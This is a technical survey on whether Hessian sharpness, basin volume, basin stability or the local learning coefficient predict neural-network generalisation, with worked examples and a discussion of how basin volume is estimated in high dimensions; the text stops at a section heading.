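# Basin size and dynamical stability as alternatives to Hessian sharpness

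## Minima, sharpness and the search for other measures

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. Training searches for parameter values at which the network's outputs match a given set of examples. In a large network, many quite different settings match the examples perfectly, and some of them predict new data far better than others. For decades, theorists have looked for a quantity, measurable at the solution itself, that would indicate a trained model's generalisation, meaning how well it predicts data outside its training set. The usual candidate is sharpness, the curvature of the training loss around the solution. Its record is mixed, so researchers have turned to basin size, which is how much parameter space belongs to a solution, and dynamical stability, which is whether the training algorithm can stay at that solution.

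### Training, and why it has many answers

Write $\theta$ for the list of parameters, $p$ for their number and $N$ for the number of training examples. The loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ on example $i$ is a non-negative number that grows as the prediction for that example gets worse. The training loss is the average:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta)$$

Gradient descent (GD) lowers this average by repeated steps downhill:

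$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here the gradient $\nabla L$ collects the slopes of the loss in every parameter, and $\eta$ is the step size, also called the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the slope on a random batch $\mathcal{B}_t$ of only $B$ examples:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{B}_t}\nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

Each SGD step is cheaper and also noisy, since every batch points in a slightly different direction.

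An interpolating minimum is a parameter setting that fits every training example exactly, so the training loss is zero. With one output per example, fitting $N$ examples imposes $N$ conditions on the $p$ parameters. When $p$ exceeds $N$, the network is overparameterised, and the interpolating minima usually form a continuous surface of dimension $p-N$. For example, suppose a model with two parameters predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, and its only training example has inputs $(1,1)$ and target 2. Every point on the line $\theta_1+\theta_2=2$ fits this example. If the true rule is $y=2x_1$, the point $(2,0)$ gives the correct output for every input, while $(0,2)$ predicts 0 for the input $(1,0)$, where the correct output is 2. The generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error, therefore varies along this line even though the training loss is zero everywhere on it.

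Real networks behave the same way. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and then evaluated all three using the loss on the 1% alone. All three were at viable minima of that loss, though test accuracy rose with the amount of training data. Training on the 1% never led to the two minima with higher test accuracy. Something other than the value of the training loss therefore selects among the minima.

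### Curvature in two parameters

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient is zero, so a small displacement $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the $p\times p$ matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For example, the Hessian of $L=\tfrac12(10\,\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$ has eigenvalues 10 and 1, so moving 0.1 from the minimum along $\theta_1$ raises the loss by 0.05, while moving 0.1 along $\theta_2$ raises it by 0.005. To compare minima, one has to reduce the eigenvalues to a single number, and there are three common ways to do this.

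- Sharpness, used without qualification, is the largest eigenvalue: 10.
- The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues: 11.
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares: $\sqrt{101}\approx 10.05$.

A second bowl, with eigenvalues 8 and 8, has sharpness 8, trace 16 and Frobenius norm about 11.3. Its largest eigenvalue is smaller than the first bowl's, but its trace and Frobenius norm are larger, so even in two dimensions the choice of measure can change which bowl ranks as sharper.

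In the one-example model above, with half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian $H$ is the same at every point on the line of solutions, with sharpness 2, so no function of $H$ can distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Curvature could be informative for deep networks only because they are nonlinear in their parameters, which lets $H$ vary between interpolating minima.

### The flat-minima idea

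The proposal that flat solutions generalise goes back to the 1990s. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flat minima allow shorter descriptions of a network, which the minimum-description-length principle associates with good generalisation. Many weights at a flat minimum can be rounded coarsely, whereas the weights at a sharp minimum need high precision because a small error in any of them ruins the fit. Their algorithm looked for the largest box around a solution inside which the training error stayed tolerable. They tested it on a noisy classification task with 200 training points and a lowest achievable error rate of 9.27%. Ten conventionally trained networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while ten flat-minimum networks ended at most 0.25 points above it. The journal version, *Flat Minima* (1997),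 defines a flat minimum by the size of the region, as a large connected part of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Curvature was adopted later, largely because it was easier to work with.

*A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (2026) describes a simpler heuristic that now circulates alongside the description-length one. If the training loss and the population loss are not too different, a flat minimiser should do well on both.

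Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) revived the idea in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* to explain why networks trained with large batches tended to do worse on test data than networks trained with small ones, even when both fitted the training set. They trained each of six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10% of the data. Because Hessian eigenvalues took too much computation, they measured sharpness as the largest relative rise in loss within a small box around the solution. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, training accuracy was 99.99% with both batch sizes. Test accuracy was 89.24% with small batches and 87.26% with large ones, while sharpness was about 9 with small batches and about 925 with large ones. They argued that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the parameters out of sharp minima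 and lets them settle only in flat ones.

Those experiments do not establish that sharpness caused the poorer generalization, because batch size and sharpness changed together. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) lists several works, including *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), which argue that changing the learning rate can compensate for the effect of batch size.

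### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic difficulty in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. For any $c>0$, $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$, so multiplying all the weights of one ReLU layer by $c$ and dividing the weights of the next layer by $c$ does not change the function the network computes. Its generalisation is therefore also unchanged.

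Rescaling the layers changes the Hessian, even though the network still computes the same function. Suppose a network with two weights computes $v\max(0,ux)$ and learns the single example $x=1$, $y=1$ under half the squared error. With $u$ positive, the interpolating minima are the points with $uv=1$, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues $u^2+v^2$ and 0. At $u=v=1$ the sharpness is 2. Multiplying $u$ by $c=10$ and dividing $v$ by $c$ raises the sharpness to 100.01. In general, the first layer's block of the Hessian shrinks by $c^2$ and the second layer's grows by $c^2$. Dinh and colleagues proved that every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has equivalent minima of arbitrarily large sharpness, and that in deeper networks many eigenvalues can be made large at once. They also showed that the low-loss region around any such minimum has infinite volume, so the original region-size definition is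 no better.

This objection refutes the claim that a network must sit at a point of low sharpness, measured in its raw parameters, in order to generalise. It does not show that training ever ends at the contrived twins. Zhang and colleagues rescaled networks in mid-training and saw flatness return quickly to typical values once training resumed. Sharpness could therefore still correlate with generalisation among the solutions that SGD finds, but whether it does must be tested empirically.

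Others have tried to fix the measure. Adaptive sharpness perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, so rescaling layers does not change the result. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures distance by the change in the network's predictions. It reports that this version of sharpness reliably predicts generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though on CIFAR-10 the relation is not monotone across all learning rates. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) defends "relative flatness", which is also invariant to rescaling. Another approach keeps sharpness unchanged but considers it together with the norm of the weights. Both appear in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds test error for networks with randomly perturbed weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points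 out that simple rescalings that reduce one of these quantities often increase the other.

### Does sharpness track generalisation in practice?

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They ranked pools of trained networks by sharpness and by test error, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. If flat minima generalise better, the correlation should be clearly positive.

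| Pool of models | Result |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, test error 21.8% to 37.2% | correlation near zero or negative |
| 72 image classifiers, nearly all fine-tuned from the CLIP model | no useful prediction of ImageNet error; flatter models consistently worse on shifted images |
| 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds | correlation never above 0.04 |

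When a model stops well short of zero training error, as large models often do, a sharpness measure partly picks up slope instead of curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among the convolutional networks, the correlation was strong within groups that shared the same data augmentation, but across the whole pool it was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. Among the transformers, one version gave −0.68. Their explanation is that sharpness mostly tracks the learning rate, and a high learning rate helps in some settings and hurts in others. They also analyzed a toy model in which average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute weights of the learned rule, which makes it a good guide when the true rule is sparse. In the same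 model, worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute weight, which suits a dense rule. If this holds beyond the toy model, no single definition of sharpness can be right for all data.

Plain Hessian measures have also done poorly in more recent tests. For GPT-2, a small language model, *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that classical sharpness is an unreliable indicator and has a strong negative correlation with the loss gap under the AdamW optimiser. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report better results from combining sharpness with complexity, though these depend on the sharpness measure. They took all pairs of networks in which one scored lower on both measures and counted how often that network had the larger generalisation gap. For a ResNet-18 without normalisation layers, this happened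 in 49.5% of cases when the measures were the Hessian trace and the weight norm, about the rate expected by chance. When they replaced the trace with the average rise in loss under random perturbations about half the size of each weight, the rate fell to 3.4%.

The size of that improvement depends on the other measure in the pair. When paired with a complexity measure computed from the network's outputs, the trace was already down to 4.1%. For one architecture, a WideResNet without normalisation, no pairing got below 27.7%. Still, the pattern recurred across most of the settings tested, which suggests that the loss some distance from the minimum carries information that the second derivative at the minimum lacks.

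Correlations cannot establish whether flatness causes generalisation, so *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) tested this by intervening on flatness. It trained small transformers on modular addition, a task where they first memorise the training examples and only much later, if at all, begin to generalise. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that penalises high loss near the current weights, produced by far the flattest solutions, but none of its 180 runs generalised. Runs with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, generalised 99% of the time, although their solutions were much sharper.

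Harwani also constructed two interpolating networks for the same data, one that uses a separate neuron for each training example and one that has learned the true rule, and proved that their Hessians have the same trace. The largest eigenvalue does not favour the true rule either. The memorising network's trace is divided equally among $N$ eigenvalues, which makes the largest as small as $N$ examples allow for that trace, so the network with the true rule is at least as sharp.

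### Two alternatives

Basin size goes back to the 1997 definition and measures how much of parameter space belongs to a solution. This can mean the region where the loss stays low or the set of starting points from which the optimiser reaches the solution, and the two are different sets. Basin size is appealing partly because a region twice as wide in each of $p$ directions has $2^p$ times the volume. With thousands of parameters, modest differences in width become enormous differences in volume, and a training run from a random start might land in a large region for that reason alone. Any definition by volume has to avoid the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues found, for instance by weighting parameter settings by their probability at initialisation.

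Dynamical stability builds on the suggestion by Keskar and colleagues that noise ejects SGD from sharp minima. A minimum is dynamically stable for a given optimiser if the optimiser, started close enough to it, stays close. Near a minimum, one GD step turns a small displacement $\delta$ into $(I-\eta H)\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Repeated steps shrink the displacement if the sharpness is below $2/\eta$ and amplify it if the sharpness is above. The Hessian therefore limits which minima a run with step size $\eta$ can settle in, but does not by itself rank the minima below that limit. For SGD, stability also depends on the batch size and the differences between training examples. The same minimum can be stable for one optimiser and unstable for another. In Harwani's construction, for example, the memorising network is stable under GD and unstable under SAM for a range of weight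 scales.

Learning theory has an older, unrelated concept of stability. Algorithmic stability, which Dinh and colleagues trace to work by Bousquet and Elisseeff in 2002, describes how much a model's predictions change when the same training procedure is run on two datasets that differ in a single example. If the predictions barely change, the generalisation gap must be small. Dynamical stability concerns displacements of the parameters with the dataset fixed, and does not by itself guarantee a small generalisation gap.

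## What the size of a basin can mean

The loss $L(\theta)=\tfrac14(\theta^2-1)^2$ has a single parameter and two minima, at −1 and 1, separated by a local maximum at 0. Even with one parameter, the size of the basin at 1 depends on the definition. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent reaches 1 from every positive starting point, so the basin of attraction is a half-line of infinite length. The low-loss basin is the connected region around 1 where the loss stays below a cutoff $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it runs only from 0.894 to 1.095. A starting point drawn from a standard normal distribution falls on the half-line with probability 0.5 and in the low-loss basin with probability 0.049. Papers use "basin size" or "basin volume" for all of these numbers and several others.

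### Where training ends and where the loss is low

The 0.5 is an effective basin size, which is the probability that the optimiser in use ends in a given set of solutions when its starting point is drawn from a stated distribution. It depends on the optimiser, whereas the low-loss basin depends only on the loss and the cutoff. The set of starting points that lead to those solutions doesn't have to contain the low-loss basin, or be contained in it. Most of the half-line has a high loss, and a run with large steps can jump out of a low-loss region.

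Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give an identity that connects the two. Let $A$ be a set of parameter settings with low loss, and let $\mu_0(A)$ be its initialisation mass, the probability that a freshly initialised network already lies in $A$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{training ends in }A)=\mu_0(A)\times\bar f(A)$$

where $\bar f(A)$ is the average factor by which training has raised the probability density inside $A$. In the one-parameter example, $0.5\approx0.049\times10.2$. If $\bar f$ were equal for two low-loss sets, the ratio of their initialisation masses would be the odds of ending in one and not the other.

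For real networks, these masses are tiny. Scherlis and Belrose estimated that random initial weights have about a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of already giving nearly the same predictions as the trained version of Pythia 31M, a small language model. Such a number is useful only when compared with the mass of a competing region.

That estimate covers only part of a low-loss region. Earlier work defined a basin as the points "in a neighborhood" of a minimum with loss below a cutoff, but Scherlis and Belrose point out that this leaves the neighbourhood undefined. They instead use the largest star domain, which is the set of all points one can reach from the solution in a straight line without the cost exceeding the cutoff. Its volume or probability mass is the local volume. The cost can be the training loss or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a network's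 predicted probabilities have moved from those of the original solution.

The straight-line condition matters because low-loss regions bend. In the two-weight network $v\max(0,ux)$ from the rescaling example, with a cutoff of 0.005, the low-loss basin is the strip where $uv$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. This strip follows the curve $uv=1$ out to infinity in both directions, but every straight line from the solution $(1,1)$ leaves it within a distance of 1.2. The rest of the strip has equally low loss, but no straight line from $(1,1)$ can reach it without first leaving the strip.

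### A single minimum has no volume

The basin of attraction has a different problem in overparameterised networks, where the basin of a single minimum can have zero volume. In the earlier linear model with one training example, the minima form the line $\theta_1+\theta_2=2$. The gradient always points along the direction $(1,1)$, so a run moves at right angles to this line and stops at the nearest point on it. The solution $(2,0)$ therefore attracts only the starting points with $\theta_1-\theta_2=2$. These form a line, which has no area, so a random starting point lies on it with probability zero.

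More generally, interpolating minima usually form a surface of dimension $p-N$. The starting points that lead to any one minimum therefore form an $N$-dimensional sheet that crosses the surface at that minimum, and this sheet has zero volume in $p$ dimensions. Only a group of minima can have a basin of positive volume, so every statement about basin size depends on how the minima are grouped.

Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, grouped minima into good and bad by test error. They conjectured that random starting points fall in the basin of the good group with probability close to 1. One can also group minima by function, such as the labels they assign to a fixed list of test inputs, or by neighbourhood, which includes everything that behaves almost like a chosen solution.

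In the linear model, with $y=2x_1$ again as the true rule, let the good group contain every solution whose prediction for the input $(1,0)$ is within 0.1 of the correct value 2. Runs end in this group when $\theta_1-\theta_2$ starts between 1.8 and 2.2, which has probability 4.2% under standard normal initialisation. An equally wide group centred on the solution $(1,1)$, which predicts 1 for the same input, has probability 11.2%. The Hessian is identical everywhere on the line, so the difference comes entirely from the initialisation, which places more starting points near $\theta_1=\theta_2$. Narrowing the tolerance to zero would bring back the original problem, because only $(2,0)$ computes the true rule exactly.

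### Basin stability

Researchers who study power grids, ecosystems and the climate ran into the same limits of local curvature and arrived at a similar probability. In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) define the basin stability of a state as the likelihood that the system returns to it after a random perturbation, which can be large.

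Their example is a simple model of the Amazon rainforest. Forest cover $C$ changes at the rate $r(1-C)C-xC$ when it is above a critical value $C_{\text{crit}}$. Below that value, growth stops and the forest dies off at the rate $xC$. With $r=1$ and $x=0.2$, the forest settles at a cover of 0.8. Near that state, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate $r-x=0.8$, whatever the value of $C_{\text{crit}}$. If a disturbance instead resets the cover to a random value between 0 and 1, the forest recovers with probability 0.7 when $C_{\text{crit}}=0.3$, but only 0.3 when a drier climate has raised $C_{\text{crit}}$ to 0.7. The linear analysis gives the same result in both climates because it depends only on the slope at the equilibrium, not on the distance to the edge of the basin.

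Menck and colleagues note that an earlier work had interpreted basin volume as the likelihood of first arriving at a state. For a neural network, arrival corresponds to training from random initial weights, and return corresponds to disturbing the trained weights and resuming training. Both likelihoods depend on the same basin but weight it by different distributions. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (Lindner and Hellmann, 2018) makes the choice of distribution explicit by defining basin stability as the volume of the basin under a chosen probability measure.

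The measured size of a basin can depend on how the starting points are chosen. Brzeski, Lazarek and colleagues (2016), in *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch*, simulated a pendulum that absorbs the vibrations of a larger mass. Runs that started from rest never led to rotation, although stable rotation exists and can be reached from other starting points. They recommend drawing starting points from the range that a real device can reach. For a network, that would mean drawing them from the initialisation scheme it actually uses.

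Despite its name, basin stability does not imply dynamical stability. For example, a point that moves round a circle with speed $1-\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is its angle, always converges to $\varphi=0$, so that state has a basin stability of 1. But a point that starts just past 0 travels round the whole circle before returning. Lindner and Hellmann warn that positive basin stability guarantees only a positive probability of return.

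Basins can also have complicated shapes. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) examines systems with fractal basin boundaries and riddled basins, in which points arbitrarily close to any point of the basin lead somewhere else. A riddled basin may have a large volume, yet an arbitrarily small perturbation can move any of its points out of the basin. With SGD, random batches can also send the same starting point to different solutions. Lindner and Hellmann handle noisy systems by assigning each starting point either a probability of reaching the set or the expected share of time a trajectory spends there.

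### The volume of a quadratic bowl

Near an isolated minimum, the low-loss basin has a simple formula. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_p$ be the eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$, all positive, and let $\delta_i$ be the displacement along the $i$-th eigenvector. The loss rises by about $\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i\delta_i^2$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives an ellipsoid whose half-width along the $i$-th direction is $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_i}$. Its volume is the product of the half-widths times $V_p$, the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $p$ dimensions:

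$$V(\varepsilon)=V_p\prod_{i=1}^{p}\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_i}}=V_p\,(2\varepsilon)^{p/2}\,(\det H)^{-1/2}$$

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so at a fixed cutoff the volume is proportional to that product raised to the power −1/2.

Basin volume can rank minima differently from sharpness. Of the two bowls compared earlier, the one with eigenvalues 10 and 1 is sharper than the one with eigenvalues 8 and 8. But its Hessian determinant is 10, compared with 64 for the other, so its low-loss basin has about 2.5 times the area. Very small eigenvalues also affect the volume much more than they affect the trace. Lowering one eigenvalue from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$ barely changes the trace but makes the volume ten times larger.

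In 1,000 dimensions, halving every width quadruples every eigenvalue and multiplies the volume by $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$. Reducing every width by 1% leaves 0.004% of the volume. Halving a single width only halves the volume, but if that width is the narrowest, the sharpness quadruples.

### Zero eigenvalues

The formula fails at interpolating minima, which are the ones that matter here. With half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian at such a minimum is an average of $N$ rank-1 matrices, one per training example. At most $N$ of its eigenvalues can be positive, and the remaining $p-N$ or more are zero, so the determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume. Each zero eigenvalue corresponds to a degenerate direction, along which the loss does not rise to second order, so the basin is infinitely wide in that direction under the quadratic approximation. Researchers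 have repaired the formula in several ways.

**Keeping the largest eigenvalues.** Wu and colleagues used the sum of the logarithms of the $k$ largest eigenvalues,

$$V(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\lambda_i$$

as an estimate of the inverse volume. They conjectured that the many near-zero eigenvalues correspond to directions along a surface of minima and the large ones to directions away from it. On that reading, $V(k)$ measures the cross-section of a valley and ignores its length. They found it almost useless for telling apart minima with similar test error, and concluded that a better measure would have to look beyond the immediate surroundings of the minimum.

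**Adding a constant.** Replacing $H$ with $H+cI$, where $c$ is a small positive number, makes every eigenvalue positive. To see where such a constant could come from, replace the hard cutoff with the weight $e^{-\text{loss}/T}$ and average it over Gaussian displacements of standard deviation $\sigma$ around the minimum. The result is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{p}\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2\lambda_i}{T}\right)^{-1/2}$$

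which is proportional to $\det(H+cI)^{-1/2}$ with $c=T/\sigma^2$. A zero eigenvalue now contributes a factor of 1. The choice of $c$ still has large effects. Suppose one minimum has ten zero eigenvalues where another has ten eigenvalues of 1, and the two are otherwise alike. With $c=10^{-4}$ the more degenerate one comes out about $10^{20}$ times larger, and with $c=10^{-6}$ about $10^{30}$ times larger.

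**Counting dimensions.** If the loss rises quadratically in $k$ directions and is constant along the others, the volume of a bounded stretch of the valley shrinks like $\varepsilon^{k/2}$ as the cutoff $\varepsilon$ falls. For a small enough cutoff, a valley with fewer such directions is larger, whatever its curvature. But this count often fails to separate interpolating minima, because they normally all have $k=N$. A minimum has a smaller $k$ only if the training examples constrain the parameters in overlapping ways.

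**The volume-scaling exponent.** Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, extends the count to losses that are not quadratic at all. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider the volume near a minimum where the population loss, the expected loss on new data, exceeds its minimum value by less than $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero,

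$$V(\varepsilon)\approx a\,\varepsilon^{\kappa}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

for some constant $a$ and whole number $m$. The exponent $\kappa$ is the local learning coefficient. For a quadratic bowl in $p$ dimensions, $\kappa=p/2$. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ at the origin, $\kappa=\tfrac14$, even though every entry of the Hessian there is zero. A lower coefficient means that the volume shrinks more slowly. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains why the definition has to be local: the same exponent taken over the whole parameter space need not single out any one solution.

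In the simplest degenerate cases, $\kappa$ is half the number of steep directions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a small network that represents six features in two dimensions and whose weights form a polygon. Going from a pentagon to a hexagon fixes three more parameters and raises $\kappa$ from 7 to 8.5. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048, compared with 0.069), but the region of comparable loss around it shrinks faster.

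The coefficient has a proven role in Bayesian learning. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, call $2\kappa$ the local effective dimension and use $\kappa$ to rank basins that fit the training data about equally well. Ignoring constant factors, the ratio of two such basins' posterior probabilities is $N$ raised to the difference in their coefficients. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 10, the basin with the lower coefficient is $10^{30}$ times more probable. Cullen and colleagues treat when SGD moves between basins as a separate question of optimisation dynamics, and Lau and colleagues say it is unknown whether the coefficient's link with generalisation holds outside the Bayesian setting.

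A low coefficient does not mean the learned function is simple, either. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter $w$ that blends two functions, $w^8f_1+(1-w^8)f_2$, where $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ a random lookup table. The identity has coefficient $\tfrac12$ and the lookup table $\tfrac1{16}$, so the model is biased towards the table. They regard the example as contrived, but it shows that the coefficient depends on how the parameters encode functions.

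The exponent also describes only the limit of small cutoffs. A region of volume $10^6\varepsilon^2$ has a higher exponent than one of volume $\varepsilon$, but it is larger at any cutoff above $10^{-6}$. Scherlis and Belrose measured volume at a range of cutoffs and found that the local volume of Pythia 31M grew roughly as $\varepsilon^{p/2}$, as it would for a bowl with no degenerate directions. They suspect this came from using KL divergence instead of the training loss, or from the Gaussian weighting, which limits the contribution of flat directions.

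### What rescaling does to each definition

Rescaling two ReLU layers by $c$ and $1/c$ does not change the function, so a measure of basin size that is meant to explain generalisation should not change either. Ordinary volume does change, because the rescaling stretches the $n_1$ weight directions of the first layer by $c$ and shrinks the $n_2$ directions of the second by $c$, which multiplies the volume of any region by $c^{\,n_1-n_2}$. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 78,400 weights in the first layer and 1,000 in the second, so even $c=1.01$ multiplies volumes by about $10^{334}$.

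The infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues found come from the same rescaling. If the loss stays below the cutoff throughout a small box around a minimum, every rescaled copy of the box has equally low loss and belongs to the same connected region. If $n_1\neq n_2$, a suitable choice of $c$ makes the copy arbitrarily large. If $n_1=n_2$, all the copies have the same volume, but one can choose infinitely many that do not overlap. In the two-weight network, a square reaching 0.04 to each side of $(1,1)$ fits inside the strip, and rescaling it by 2, 4, 8 and so on produces infinitely many separate rectangles, each with the same area as the square.

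Even when the region is restricted to straight lines, its volume can still be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose trained a small network on images of handwritten digits in which some pixels are never used. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the outputs, so the star domain extends to infinity along them. Measuring the region by initialisation mass solves this problem because a probability cannot exceed 1. For example, the two-weight network's entire infinite strip has a mass of about 1.3% under standard normal initialisation.

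Initialisation mass is still not invariant under rescaling, even for the star domain alone. Rescaling maps straight lines to straight lines, so with $c=10$ it carries the star domain around $(1,1)$ exactly onto the one around $(10,\,0.1)$. The two domains have equal areas because $n_1=n_2$ in this network. However, the first has a mass of at least 0.03% and the second less than 0.0001%, because standard normal initialisation rarely produces a weight near 10.

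| Measure of size | Effect of rescaling the solution |
|---|---|
| Effective basin size of all settings that compute a given function | none |
| Volume of the whole low-loss basin | none, but infinite for every minimum |
| Initialisation mass of the whole low-loss basin | none |
| Volume of the star domain | multiplied by $c^{\,n_1-n_2}$ where finite |
| Initialisation mass of the star domain | changes |
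| Top-$k$ eigenvalues, or determinant with an added constant | changes |
| Number of steep directions; local learning coefficient | none |

Rescaling a solution leaves its learning coefficient unchanged because, as Lau and colleagues prove, a smooth and invertible change of variables can multiply small volumes only by a bounded factor, which does not affect the exponent. The initialisation mass of the whole low-loss basin is also unchanged, because the original solution and its rescaled copies all lie in the same connected region. This second reason is less useful, since solutions that generalise very differently can share that region too. In the linear model, a single low-loss strip contains both $(2,0)$, which computes the true rule, and $(0,2)$, which does not. A cutoff on how much the network's outputs change on further inputs, such as the KL cutoff of Scherlis and Belrose, separates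 these two solutions.

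## How basin volume is estimated in high dimensions

The usual way to estimate a neural network's basin volume is to start from the trained solution and measure how far the low-loss region extends in many random directions. Scattering random points and counting how many land in the basin does not work in a space with thousands of dimensions, because practically all of them miss. Measuring outward from the solution takes little compute, but it usually gives log volumes that are much too low.

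### Measuring along random directions

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used this method to compare minima. From a minimum, draw a random unit vector $u$, with every direction equally likely. Move outward until the training loss passes a cutoff, which they set at 0.1, and record the distance $r(u)$. In a narrow cone around $u$, the region extends to about $r(u)$. The volume of a cone in $p$ dimensions grows as the $p$-th power of its length, so this cone has $r(u)^p$ times the volume of the same cone cut off at distance 1. Averaging over all directions gives

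$$V=V_p\,\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[r(u)^p\right]$$

where $V_p$ is again the volume of the unit ball. Huang and colleagues averaged over 3,000 directions.

The formula is easy to check on the bowl with eigenvalues 10 and 1. At a cutoff of 0.05, its low-loss region is an ellipse with half-widths 0.1 and 0.316. The average of $r^2$ over all directions is the product of the half-widths, 0.0316, and multiplying by $\pi$ gives the ellipse's area, 0.099.

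The method uses a single radius for each direction, so it measures only the star domain. If a line leaves the region and enters it again further out, the second stretch does not count. Huang and colleagues defined the basin this way because the volume is efficient to compute, and they left open which definition is right for networks whose layers can be rescaled.

Fan and colleagues account for rescaling by multiplying each component of a random direction by the norm of the layer or filter it belongs to. This measures distance in units of the network's own weights, so rescaling the layers no longer changes the result. They used 500 directions per minimum and 50,000 passes over the dataset, or about 100 loss evaluations per direction. That grid is coarse for estimating volume, because their main MNIST network has about 235,000 parameters and lengthening a radius by 1% multiplies its contribution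 by about $10^{1000}$. Some of their minima had identical estimated volumes, which they attributed to insufficient resolution. Binary search finds the basin's edge more precisely with fewer evaluations, though it can jump over a narrow ridge and record a later crossing.

### Why the estimate comes out low

With $p=10{,}000$, a radius 1% longer than another counts $1.01^{10{,}000}\approx10^{43}$ times as much. The average over $K$ directions is therefore almost entirely its largest term:

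$$\log\hat V\approx\log V_p+p\log r_{\max}-\log K$$

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over infinitely many repetitions is the true volume. But that average can depend on directions too rare to appear in any practical sample.

Consider an ellipsoid in 10,000 dimensions with half-width 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. Its volume is that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of the half-widths, about 3.16. A random direction has about half of its squared length in each group of axes, so

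$$\frac{1}{r^2}\approx\frac12\left(\frac{1}{1^2}+\frac{1}{10^2}\right),\qquad r\approx1.41$$

A single direction therefore gives a volume about 3,500 orders of magnitude too small. Estimates from different directions have a standard deviation of only about 30 orders of magnitude, so their spread would not reveal the error. The directions that contribute most of the true average have about 99% of their squared length in the wide axes, and a random draw produces one about once in $10^{3500}$ attempts. Scherlis and Belrose show that for ellipsoids in high dimensions, $r^2$ is generally close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths, which is never larger than their geometric mean.

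Large overestimates are very unlikely. The estimator is never negative and its mean is the true volume, so by Markov's inequality the estimate is at least $m$ times that volume with probability at most $1/m$. An overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude, for example, has probability at most $10^{-100}$. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the result as a very confident lower bound.

However, two lower bounds do not establish which of two basins is larger. A ball of radius 2 would appear about 1,500 orders of magnitude larger than the ellipsoid above, when it is about 2,000 orders smaller. Fan and colleagues argue that relative sizes are still usable, because the differences between their minima exceed the numerical errors and the same trends appear with 50 directions as with 500. The match between 50 and 500 directions is weak evidence, since both sample sizes would also give the same wrong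 answer for the ellipsoid. Their argument is stronger for MNIST, where ranking the basins by mean, minimum or maximum radius mostly gives the same order. If the compared basins also have similarly uneven widths, the biases should roughly cancel. For one of their simpler tasks, separating points on a two-dimensional spiral, the choice of cutoff could change which minimum looked larger.

### Sampling the wide directions more often

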